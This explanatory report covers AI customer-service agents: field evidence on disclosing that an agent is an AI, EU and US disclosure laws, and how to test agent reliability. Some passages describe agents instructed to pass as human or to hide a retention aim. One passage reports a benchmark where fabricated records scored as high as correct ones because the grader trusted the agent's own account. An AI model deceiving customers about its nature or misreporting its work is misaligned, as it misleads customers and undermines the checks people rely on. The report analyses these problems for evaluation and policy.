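Two details of the design will matter when results appear. The entry describes random assignment by individual, but also describes putting everyone due for a call on a given day into the same group. If so, the trial compares at most 26 days rather than 8,000 independent customers, and one bad day could noticeably affect the result. The standard introduction gives the agent's name and the purpose of the call, but the entry doesn't specify whether it mentions AI. If the introduction doesn't mention AI, the extra sentence would disclose the AI as well as justify it, and the trial could not separate the two effects.

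### When the customer is the one asking for help

People who contact support about a missing parcel might react more mildly to being told that the agent is an AI than people who receive an unexpected call, because they have a reason to stay in the conversation. However, none of the recent field studies of customers who make contact themselves compares the same agent with and without disclosure.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Of 647 support workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled their standard chats, while the other 345 answered everything themselves. Customers rated standard chats 0.41 points lower out of five when the AI was involved. The share who returned with the same problem within a week rose by about two percentage points, but this increase was statistically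 significant in only one of two analyses.

The mismatch was larger in the chats that the AI completed alone. These took about half as long as similar chats with staff and led to about as many repeat contacts, so by that measure the AI solved about as many problems. Customers still rated these chats 0.86 points lower.

Wang and colleagues think the AI's style of communication is the likely reason. Customers' dislike of machines could also be the reason, but the researchers don't report whether Taobao told customers about the AI. Some customers evidently suspected they were talking to one, because the researchers list doubts about who was answering among the ways a chat could go wrong. Customers rated only 17% of chats, so the scores may not represent everyone.

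The evidence on handover is clearer. When a request went beyond the AI's abilities and a worker took over, ratings were as high as in chats that workers handled from the start. When the software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts six points higher. Workers also made less effort in these chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Customers who know from the start that an AI is answering can ask for a person before they get frustrated.

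Customers may also need time to get used to an AI. When a large telecom company introduced a voice AI, callers asked for a person more often at first, according to *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (2023). That increase was temporary. Complaints also fell, and they stayed lower.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested a sales chatbot that greeted website visitors with "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the AI went on to buy, book or become a promising lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Tannenbaum's company makes the chatbot, and the trial had no version that left out the disclosure. The comparison also excludes visitors who read the greeting and decided not to chat. Like the truck drivers who hung up, many visitors could have done this without lowering the success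 rate among those who stayed.

Customers seem to care a great deal about being able to reach a person. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% said it was essential that companies using it also let them reach a human. Those unwilling to use AI for service most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

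These answers are about reaching a person rather than about disclosure, but the two are connected, because a customer who thinks "Sam" is a person has no reason to ask for one. The survey suggests that a company could lose fewer callers by following "I'm an AI" with "and you can ask for a person at any time", though Gartner measured opinions, not behavior.

### The claim that a quarter of callers hang up

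Willing (2025), in the trade press article *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, gave a much larger estimate of the negative effect of disclosure. The article reported that around 4% of callers abandon a call with a human agent, compared with nearly 25% when they realise they are speaking to an AI.

Both figures come from *Robots Reveal Yourself* by Answering Service Care, a company that sells call answering by people. Only the 4% is a measurement, based on an abandonment rate of 4.04% across roughly a million of the company's own calls. The company describes the other figure as "projected" in its notes on method, and it reports no calls that an AI answered. The projection is presumably based on its survey of 2,000 Americans, 22% of whom said they would hang up on an AI.

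The two percentages probably don't measure the same behaviour either. Call centres normally count a call as abandoned if the caller gives up before anyone answers. An AI that answers immediately could nearly eliminate abandoned calls and still lose callers after its greeting.

The number also grew when it was repeated. Logan Shooster, a vice-president at the company, told Willing that abandonment of disclosed AI calls is close to 30%, and that a third of people hang up immediately. The company campaigns for compulsory disclosure, and if its estimate were right, such a law would move customers from AI services to firms like itself. The law could still be a good idea, but the estimate is no basis for deciding whether it is. The 11-point drop among truck drivers was actually measured, and it is about half as large as the claimed jump.

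### Prejudice or a useful warning

One argument against disclosure is that it makes customers turn away good service for a bad reason. The 2019 chatbot was just as good at selling after it said it was a chatbot, but customers thought it knew less. People also treat AI worse when the quality of service is not at issue. In an online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), players in economic games were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions. They did not react this way when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a model, as many customers are when an agent doesn't say it is an AI.

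This prejudice hurts customers as well as companies. Someone who hangs up on an AI agent that could have moved their booking in two minutes may wait half an hour for an employee to do it.

However, a drop in sales is poor evidence that customers made a mistake. People may refuse a machine more easily because they don't feel obliged to be polite, much as the Chinese borrowers more readily broke promises made to an AI. If a customer accepts a loan partly to avoid disappointing a friendly caller, disclosure removes a pressure that should not have been there. This matters less in support, where the customer wants the company to act.

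Customers may also be reacting to real differences between AI and human agents. *Emotion vs. information* (Jing, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human calls at a securities company and concluded that the AI's advantage in providing information could raise customers' interest, while its lack of empathy lowered it.

The argument for disclosure is that customers make decisions that depend on who is answering. If they know it is an AI, they can check a surprising answer against the company's written policy, ask for a person before the conversation goes wrong, and decide what to reveal. Shooster argues that whatever people tell an AI may be stored and used as training data. Companies record calls with staff too, so the difference is smaller than Shooster implies, but customers can't weigh it unless they know an AI is involved.

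### How the agent's error rate changes the answer

Both arguments can be right, for different agents. Suppose a customer checks an answer only when the agent has said it is an AI. Let e be the chance that the answer is wrong, q the chance that a check reveals the mistake, L the customer's loss from acting on it and c the cost of checking. The average value of the announcement to the customer is then

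value = e × q × L − c

Suppose a check takes $10 worth of the customer's time and catches 80% of mistakes. A wrong answer about a fare might cost $650, roughly what Moffatt won in damages from Air Canada, and one about a delivery fee might cost $20.

| Chance of a wrong answer | $650 at stake | $20 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$4.80 | −$9.84 |
| 5% | +$16.00 | −$9.20 |
| 20% | +$94.00 | −$6.80 |

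With $650 at stake, disclosure helps the customer once the agent is wrong more than about 1.9% of the time. Below that, it mostly causes needless checking, which is the harm that the prejudice argument describes. With $20 at stake, checking wouldn't pay unless the agent was wrong more than 60% of the time, so a sensible customer would ignore the warning. (The calculation leaves out privacy and the wish to speak to a person, which can make disclosure worthwhile even if the agent never errs.)

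Today's agents fall on both sides of that line. The best ones fail one or two in a hundred of the simplest telecom test tasks but almost half of the hardest bank ones. If an agent says only "I'm an AI", customers have to guess its error rate, and those who guess from a bad experience with an old chatbot will check a good agent's work too much.

Whether a company benefits from disclosure also depends on how reliable its agent is. *Trust me, I'm a bot* reports experiments in which disclosure made customers less likely to stay with a company when the service was critical, because they trusted the chatbot less. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made them more likely to stay. A company with an unreliable agent may therefore gain by disclosing that it is an AI, perhaps because customers then blame the machine rather than the company. The interests of company and customer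 conflict most in critical services, because that is where wrong answers harm customers most and disclosure most reduces their trust.

More informative announcements might serve customers better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a political policy. The bot moved views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when it had no label and by 13.1 points, practically the same, when it had a prominent AI label. At least 98% in each group knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. The bot moved their views by only 6.3 points.

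Customer service is very different from political persuasion, but some service agents also have aims that customers can't see. A phone company's agent could truthfully say it is an AI without mentioning that the company instructed it to talk people out of cancelling. A customer who has already recognised the AI would probably find it more useful to be told about that instruction than to be told it is an AI.

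## What the law requires companies to tell customers

Companies can lose callers by announcing that an agent is an AI, so some would rather not do it. European Union law has required the announcement for most support agents since 2 August 2026. The United States has no general federal rule and leaves much of this to the states. California's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also gives customers a way to reach a person.

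### Who has to tell customers in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the "provider" of an AI system to design it so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", clearly and no later than the first interaction. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current wording. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

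A vendor that sells a shop a finished agent is the provider, and a shop that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. Many cases fall in between, because the vendor supplies the software while the shop writes the instructions and names the agent. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that retrains someone else's system and puts it into use under its own name also becomes a provider. It is less clear whether rewriting the instructions has the same effect.

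A company that deploys an AI agent can write instructions that stop nearly any model from disclosing that it is an AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act places no separate duty on a deployer that tells an agent bought from a vendor to call itself "Sam" and pass as human. The European Commission holds the vendor responsible for informing customers, whoever uses the agent. This gives vendors a reason to put the notice in code that deployers can't edit. The deployer could still break the EU's older ban on misleading commercial practices.

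Article 50 imposes no duty on laboratories for a model on its own. The Commission only encourages them to build disclosure into their models, so laboratories can choose whether to follow the proposal by Gausen and colleagues that every model should disclose that it is an AI when asked.

The duty to disclose AI covers an ordinary inbound support call answered by AI, since the Commission lists customer-support chatbots and voice assistants among its examples. Simple rule-based replies are not AI under the Act, so an old phone menu doesn't need a disclosure. An email that an employee drafts with AI, properly reviews and sends doesn't need one either. But a company can't avoid the duty just because a person could have stepped in.

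### What counts as telling them

The Act prescribes no particular words. For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A special tone may accompany the statement but can't replace it. The guidelines also reject several weaker notices:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- the word "assistant" with nothing to show that it means a machine
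- a general notice that services on the website use AI
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs"

A notice that people can easily overlook does not count either. That probably rules out the small welcome message that Twilio says customers scroll past.

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where being misled is riskier. Its examples include insurance, financial advice and complaints handling. Complaints are a large part of customer service, so many companies may need to give reminders too.

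The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever somebody asks or seems confused. On average, the customer-service agents in *RealityTest* fell far short of this. The duty also applies to agents that work for customers. A personal assistant that phones a hair salon has to tell the staff that it is an AI and whom it is calling for.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

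### When the AI is obvious

A provider can skip the notice if the AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". To apply this test, the Commission first asks who is likely to use the system, then what an average member of that group would notice. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left".

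A coding assistant sold only to professional developers passes this test, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may take for a human's does not. The Commission also rules out the exception when members of the public, including children, elderly people and others less likely to recognise an AI, can reach the system. On that reading, the exception almost never applies to a support line.

A company could argue in court that the average shopper now expects a bot. That argument would be easier to make for an agent with a robotic voice because, under the guidelines, a human-sounding voice makes the AI less obvious. Filler words like the ones YunYou's chatbot used to keep drivers on the phone would therefore count against the company.

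A second exception covers AI that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime. It does not apply to systems that the public can use to report crimes, so a bank's AI fraud hotline has to identify itself as AI.

### The 2026 amendments and the fines

The EU amended the AI Act a few weeks before Article 50 was due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Customers can't detect these marks without software, so companies must still tell them when they are talking to an AI. That duty kept its August date, and it applies to agents that were already in use.

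The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, and the amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms. A start-up vendor with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. If the vendor is the only provider, the limit depends on the vendor's turnover, even when the undisclosed agent answers calls for a large retailer.

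### California's 2019 bot law

California has had a law on bots since July 2019, but it does not require every chatbot to identify itself. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a company breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

- It uses a bot to communicate online with somebody in California.
- It intends to mislead that person about the bot being artificial.
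- It does this to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
- Its aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A company that clearly discloses its bot is not liable under California's anti-bot law. The law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary phone calls. AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises The Stakes For The Use Of AI Influencers* reports that the law also doesn't cover bots that help people pay a bill or solve a problem with a product, since they don't promote a sale. The article puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation.

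California's ban on misleading bots in sales might apply to a website agent that poses as a person and lies about prices to sell an upgrade, but it is unlikely to apply to one that handles a return without disclosing that it is a bot. A later bill, AB 410, aimed to simplify the law into a duty to disclose bots, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists customer service among the settings where people should know what they are talking to. When the state passed a separate law on customer-service chatbots in September 2026, the official summary of existing law still described the sales ban.

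### Fifteen minutes, or an appointment

That separate law is AB 1609, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives its final text. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the country, and protects customers whose account address is in California. Hospitals and credit-reporting agencies are exempt, as are telecom and water services that comply with certain state service rules. The definition of "services" also excludes those with a free option and a paid upgrade. On one reading, an app with a free version falls outside the law even when a paying user needs help.

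A covered business must not present its chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human, in the medium the customer is using. On the phone, that presumably means saying it aloud. The law defines a chatbot by its natural-language interface and human-like responses, which seems broad enough to include a voice agent. Unlike Article 50, the law puts the duty on the company whose customers the agent serves, so a shop can't leave disclosure to its vendor.

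During regular business hours, the company must also give customers a simple way to ask for a person, for instance through a menu or a spoken request. It then has to make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day

Because the text does not make the appointment a last resort, a company could apparently offer one to everybody, and a customer who asks for a person at ten on Tuesday morning might not speak to one until Wednesday. Once a person has answered, the company must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour.

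A company shows good faith by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. A company with a sensible staffing plan that misses the 15-minute target on an unusually busy afternoon has probably not broken the law. The disclosure rules have no such allowance. Emails, web forms and voicemail are exempt from the target. A company that offers no phone support when the law takes effect does not have to add it, as long as customers can promptly reach a person in another way.

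The bill was stricter at first. In January it required companies to connect customers to a person within five minutes, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author. When the bill passed the Assembly in May, his office described the requirement as a good-faith effort to do so within 15 minutes. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, then asked lawmakers to clarify that callbacks and appointments would satisfy the requirement. The final law accepts appointments.

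A commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicted that companies would schedule a call for the next day and then claim the customer hadn't picked up. The law doesn't require companies to keep records of their call attempts, so such a claim could be hard to disprove.

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already preparing by building the handover to a human into their products. Zendesk has also stopped charging clients for the AI's part of conversations that a human finishes.

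### Utah and Maine

Utah passed one of the first American laws on generative AI in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. The narrowed law requires a company that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only when the customer clearly asks. Members of licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving personal medical or financial advice. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation.

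The Utah rule applies when a customer calls support, but it probably helps few customers, because people in *RealityTest* seldom asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Someone who tests for a bot by asking for a pancake recipe has probably not made a clear request under the law.

Maine's 2025 law is broader than California's. It forbids businesses from using a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly notifies the consumer. The law covers both spoken and written conversations and applies regardless of the business's intent. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice under existing state law. Maine has no revenue threshold like California's, so small shops also have to disclose that their phone agents aren't human.

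### Federal rules on AI voices

The main federal ruling on AI voices covers calls that companies make, not calls they receive. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Companies therefore generally need a person's consent before calling them with an AI voice, and have to identify the business responsible for the call. They do not have to say that the voice is AI-generated.

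In August 2024 the FCC proposed adding that requirement, but the proposal is not binding unless the FCC adopts it. If adopted unchanged, it would still not apply to a customer who phones a support line, because its draft definition of an AI-generated call covers only outbound calls.

Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The introduced version would require companies to disclose the use of AI at the start of a customer-service call and to transfer callers to a person in the United States if they ask. It is also a labour bill, and would penalise companies that move call-centre jobs abroad. It has no force unless Congress passes it.

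### One undisclosed call in six places

Suppose Mei Davis phones a large shop to return a water bottle. The shop bought its AI agent from a vendor and named it Sam. Sam has a natural voice and never mentions AI, and Davis doesn't ask.

| Where she lives | Must Sam disclose that it is an AI? | Who is responsible? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, at the start | Usually the vendor | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
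| California, before 2027 | Almost certainly not | – | – |
| California, from 2027 | Yes, if a reasonable person is likely to be misled | The shop | $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |
| Maine | Yes, if a reasonable consumer may be misled | The shop | Set by the state's unfair-trade law |
| Utah | No, because she didn't ask | – | – |
| A US state with no such law | Probably not | – | – |

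In the last case, general consumer-protection law still forbids deception. The usual federal test is whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Sam's silence probably isn't deceptive under that test when Davis is only returning a water bottle, because she would have asked for the same return either way. If she asked "Are you a real person?" and Sam answered yes, the case against the shop would be stronger, and stronger still if the lie led her to buy something or reveal her medical history.

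From January, California's law gives customers the right to speak to a person if they ask for one, as long as they call during business hours. Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't give them this right, although other European or national rules might.

### Who enforces the rules

In the EU, anybody can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The Commission's AI Office supervises instead when the same company provides both the model and the agent built on it, such as an AI lab that sells its own support agent. The 2026 amendment lets the office demand access to these systems, inspect premises and order companies to keep data. The office must also publish its decisions against companies, including the company's name and any penalty.

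In California, only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, and customers can't sue under it. The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which the law leaves open. If each undisclosed call is a separate violation, 1,000 calls could cost a company up to $9,995,000. If the whole practice counts as one violation, the limit is $5,000, or 0.001% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

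Prosecutors can't bring a case under AB 1609 before January 2027, and the EU duty was only four months old in early December 2026, so too little time has passed for a record of decisions to build up under either. In a well-known federal case involving an AI voice, the FCC fined a political consultant $6 million in September 2024 over calls that imitated President Biden. The violation was the use of a false caller ID, and the case did not involve customer service.

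Customers who never realise that Sam is an AI won't complain, so an authority would probably find more cases by phoning support lines itself.

### No minimum for accuracy or resolution

None of these disclosure rules sets a minimum for how often an agent must give the right answer or solve the problem, so an agent could disclose that it is an AI on every call and misstate the refund policy each time without breaking them. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether people can get credit, but ordinary support agents are not in that category.

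California's right to speak to a human also does not guarantee someone who can resolve the problem. The California Chamber of Commerce asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would do, or only one "capable of resolving the issue". The final law requires a person who provides customer service or support, but that person does not need the authority to approve a refund. A company could comply by connecting callers to staff who can only take a message.

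An earlier California law requires food delivery platforms to let customers promptly reach a person if automation can't address their issue, CX Dive reports. Under AB 1609, the customer only has to ask. The food delivery law comes closer to regulating results because its requirement depends on whether the AI has failed, but it still doesn't require the platform to solve the problem.

Customers who lose money because of a wrong answer mostly have to rely on older law, as Moffatt did against Air Canada. Utah has barred companies accused of breaking its consumer-protection law from using the defence that the AI, rather than the company, made the false statement.

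## What a convincing test of reliability and disclosure would measure

The disclosure laws set no minimum for accuracy, so anyone who wants to know how reliable an agent is has to test it. The test has to cover one deployed agent, such as an airline's, with its own policy, tools and customers. The model's benchmark scores and the company's own resolution rate cannot replace this test.

### Choosing the requests

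The tester begins by choosing one version of the model and its settings, the instructions, the policy text, the help pages and the tool code, and keeps them all unchanged throughout the test. If the vendor switches models halfway through, the results will mix two different agents. The agent runs on a copy of the airline's database so that test refunds don't move real money.

The requests come from the airline's own records. They have to include contacts that staff handled and contacts that customers abandoned, because a sample of chats the AI completed would leave out much of what it does badly. The sample also needs enough rare requests to measure how well the agent handles them. Suppose 70% of contacts are about flight times, 25% are booking changes and 5% are refund disputes, and the tester takes 100 of each. If the agent gets 95, 80 and 50 of them right, its plain average is 75%. Weighted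 by how often customers ask, it is 89% (0.70 × 95 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 50). A customer with a refund dispute would still want to know that the agent gets only half of those right. Each type should also include easy and hard cases, such as a cancellation for one passenger and one for a family that has already flown the first leg.

Two people who know the policy then separately write down the correct outcome for each request, including when the agent should refuse or hand the customer over to a person, and resolve any disagreements. This step matters because nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks turned out to be faulty.

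*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. The airline needs the second figure, because next month's customers will bring new requests. That figure has a larger margin of error because it must also account for chance in which requests the tester drew.

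### Repeating and varying each request

Five attempts per request is a reasonable start, and it is the number the Princeton reliability researchers recommend in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, also found that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs. They varied the information, time, model and other settings of an agent that did scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished on some of the five runs but not on others. It had at most 20 minutes and often ran out of time, so the 42% figure probably doesn't apply to agents that handle refunds.

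The tester also rewrites the requests to match how customers write and speak. In *Lost in Simulation*, Americans typed requests to a GPT-4o agent at τ-bench's shop. The agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Detecting an 11-point gap with 80% probability takes about 300 conversations per group, so a test with 20 callers per accent would usually miss a gap that size.

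A test of phone agents should use real people as callers. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 21 benchmarks that test whether a voice agent completes tasks, and only five used real human speech.

The tester should test tool faults in separate runs. The tester can make a booking request time out after the booking has gone through, or have a search return only the first page of results. The airline should report these results separately, because the success rate in these runs depends on how many faults the tester injects.

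### Separating the build, the request and the run

An agent's measured success rate can differ from the true rate for several reasons, and more testing reduces only some of them. With b builds, n requests and r runs of each request on each build, the variance of the average is

Var = σ²_build/b + σ²_request/n + σ²_build×request/(bn) + σ²_run/(bnr)

Here σ²_build measures how much builds differ in overall success, and σ²_request measures how much requests differ in difficulty. The build×request term measures variation from requests that suit one build better than another, and σ²_run measures chance variation between runs.

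The table uses invented but plausible values of 0.01, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.06, in the order they appear in the formula. The last corresponds to an outcome consistency of 0.76, in the middle of the range the Princeton researchers measured. Each entry is a standard error, the typical distance between the measured and true success rates, in percentage points.

| Design | Conversations | Error for this build | Error for the model across builds |
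|---|---|---|---|
| 1 build, 300 requests, 1 run | 300 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| 1 build, 300 requests, 5 runs | 1,500 | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| 1 build, 1,500 requests, 1 run | 1,500 | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| 5 builds, 300 requests, 1 run | 1,500 | 2.3 each | 4.8 |

New requests improve an estimate of one build's average success rate more than repeats do. Repeats are still necessary to find out whether the agent treats identical requests alike.

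A tester learns almost nothing about other builds by running one build repeatedly. The first term of the formula doesn't contain r, so it stays at 0.01 even after a million runs. Estimating that term requires comparing at least two builds.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) made this kind of calculation with about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. They separated the model from its scaffold, the software in the build that connects the model to tools. Their measure of reliability runs from 0, when a ranking is all noise, to 1. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of models regardless of scaffold. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

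An airline can therefore compare two finished agents quite precisely, but it can't infer much about its own agent from a vendor's result at another airline, even if both use the same model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found that switching between τ-bench's four scaffolds changed one model's score by as much as 27 points, though some of that could be chance.

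Testing only a few builds can leave the reliability of a ranking very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used four scaffolds and a handful of models to estimate a similar coefficient for safety tests. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking of models could have been worthless or fairly dependable.

The airline should repeat the test after every change of model or policy, and also at regular intervals, because a vendor may change something without announcing it. Reusing the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty cancel out. With the values above, 300 requests and five runs, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 1.7 points with the same requests and 2.7 with new ones. If the policy has changed, the airline should update the correct outcomes before reusing the requests.

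### Ruling out a severe error

A success rate of 90% is a poor measure of how likely the agent is to cancel the wrong passenger's ticket. Before the test starts, the tester should define severe errors, such as revealing another customer's details or paying a large refund against the rules.

If the agent makes a severe error in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 conversations without a severe error leave rates up to about 3% plausible. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 conversations without a severe error. If one of those 3,000 contains a severe error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 630.

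A fairly safe agent can easily fail this test. An agent that makes a severe error in 1 of 2,000 conversations has a 78% chance of making at least one such error in 3,000 conversations. Reporting the upper limit is therefore more informative than reporting a pass or fail.

The 3,000 conversations also have to involve different requests. Ten attempts at each of 300 requests would provide less information, because an agent that handles a request safely once will probably do so again. If the correlation between attempts at the same request is 0.5, those 3,000 conversations provide as much information as about 545 independent ones (3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The airline needs two samples, a smaller one with repeats to measure consistency and a large one without repeats to look for severe errors.

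### Checking the records

An agent's statement that it has moved a booking is poor evidence that it did. Zhang and colleagues audited their own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's description of its work. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, while correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398 points.

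Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations of voice agents checked outside records or the actions the agent had carried out. Looser checks can miss many errors. In one example they give, the voice model NemotronLabs VoiceChat scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool, but got the complete call right, including every input, only 33.0% of the time.

Customers' own judgments of whether an agent succeeded often differ from the result of the database check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of the disagreement must come from the faulty answer keys, since the study used all the original airline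 tasks. But customers also can't see the database, so they may be happy with a change that was never made.

So the tester needs to take both measures more than once. After a week and again after a month, the tester checks whether the refund arrived and whether the customer contacted the airline again by any channel, and asks the customer whether the problem is still solved. These follow-ups require real customers, because a simulated customer cannot receive an actual refund.

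### Comparing the agent with staff

The airline's staff should handle the same requests without knowing which ones are tests, and the graders should judge each outcome without knowing whether the AI or staff produced it. For live requests, the airline can randomly assign customers to the AI or to staff, as the Chinese lender did with its borrowers. Telling an 80% success rate from an 84% one takes about 1,440 conversations each for the AI and the staff, so detecting small differences requires a large test.

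Benchmarks usually don't compare AI agents with human ones. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 2,500 scenarios built from public complaints about airlines, hotels, shops and other services. They acknowledge that they can't say whether a person would have done better, because the study included no human agents.

### Whether a model can grade the conversations

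Software can compare databases, but it can't easily tell whether an agent gave misleading advice or should have asked for confirmation. Many companies have a second language model judge the transcript.

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), who work at the customer-service software company Sprinklr, tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*. Three trained people scored 242 voice-agent conversations, 120 about retail and 122 about telecom, and so did GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The conversations came from three set-ups: an agent with no description of the customer, one with a fixed description, and one that inferred the customer's needs during the conversation.

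| Average score | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: reaching the goal despite misheard speech | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Telecom: efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Retail: safety of irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: efficient use of turns | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The models' judgments of efficiency roughly matched people's, but their judgments of safety were very different. Singh and colleagues think handovers to staff explain much of the disagreement. When a locked SIM card makes a handover the right choice, the models sometimes count it as a failure.

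Across ten such averages, the correlation between human and model scores was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 in retail, but 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom. The retail figures are inflated because one of the ten measures, the number of turns needed to recover from an error, has much larger values than the others and dominates the calculation. Without it, the published averages give retail correlations of about 0.70 and 0.76. All these correlations compare averages rather than individual conversations, so a model could match every average and still misjudge many calls.

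The set-up affected the size of the gaps more than their direction. In telecom, the human score for irreversible actions was 5.5 times GPT-4.1's with no description of the customer and 4.0 times with inferred needs. A retail measure of whether the agent's requests for confirmation were necessary was less stable. GPT-5's score was close to the human score in two set-ups and about half of it in the third. Each set-up used different conversations, which may have caused some of these shifts.

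The human scores have problems too. In one telecom set-up, the three scorers' average counts of the turns needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0. One scorer's retail averages are identical on every measure in all three set-ups, which is unlikely for three different sets of conversations. The comparison with the models uses only the first scorer's results.

Ng and colleagues have better evidence because they compared individual conversations. Three people and several models rated how fairly the agent had treated the customer in 200 complaints. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.83 with the people's combined ratings, about as high as the people's correlations with each other. However, each of the four models they used as judges favoured agents from its own family, by 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations.

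A model judge therefore seems good enough to rank the quality of complaint handling, preferably if it comes from a different laboratory than the agent's model. It isn't yet reliable enough to show that severe errors are rare. If the judge catches only a share s of severe errors and finds none in n conversations, the upper limit on their rate is 3/(s × n). A judge that misses half of the severe errors needs twice as many conversations to reach the same limit. The tester can learn s only by having people grade enough known errors.

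### Limits of simulated customers

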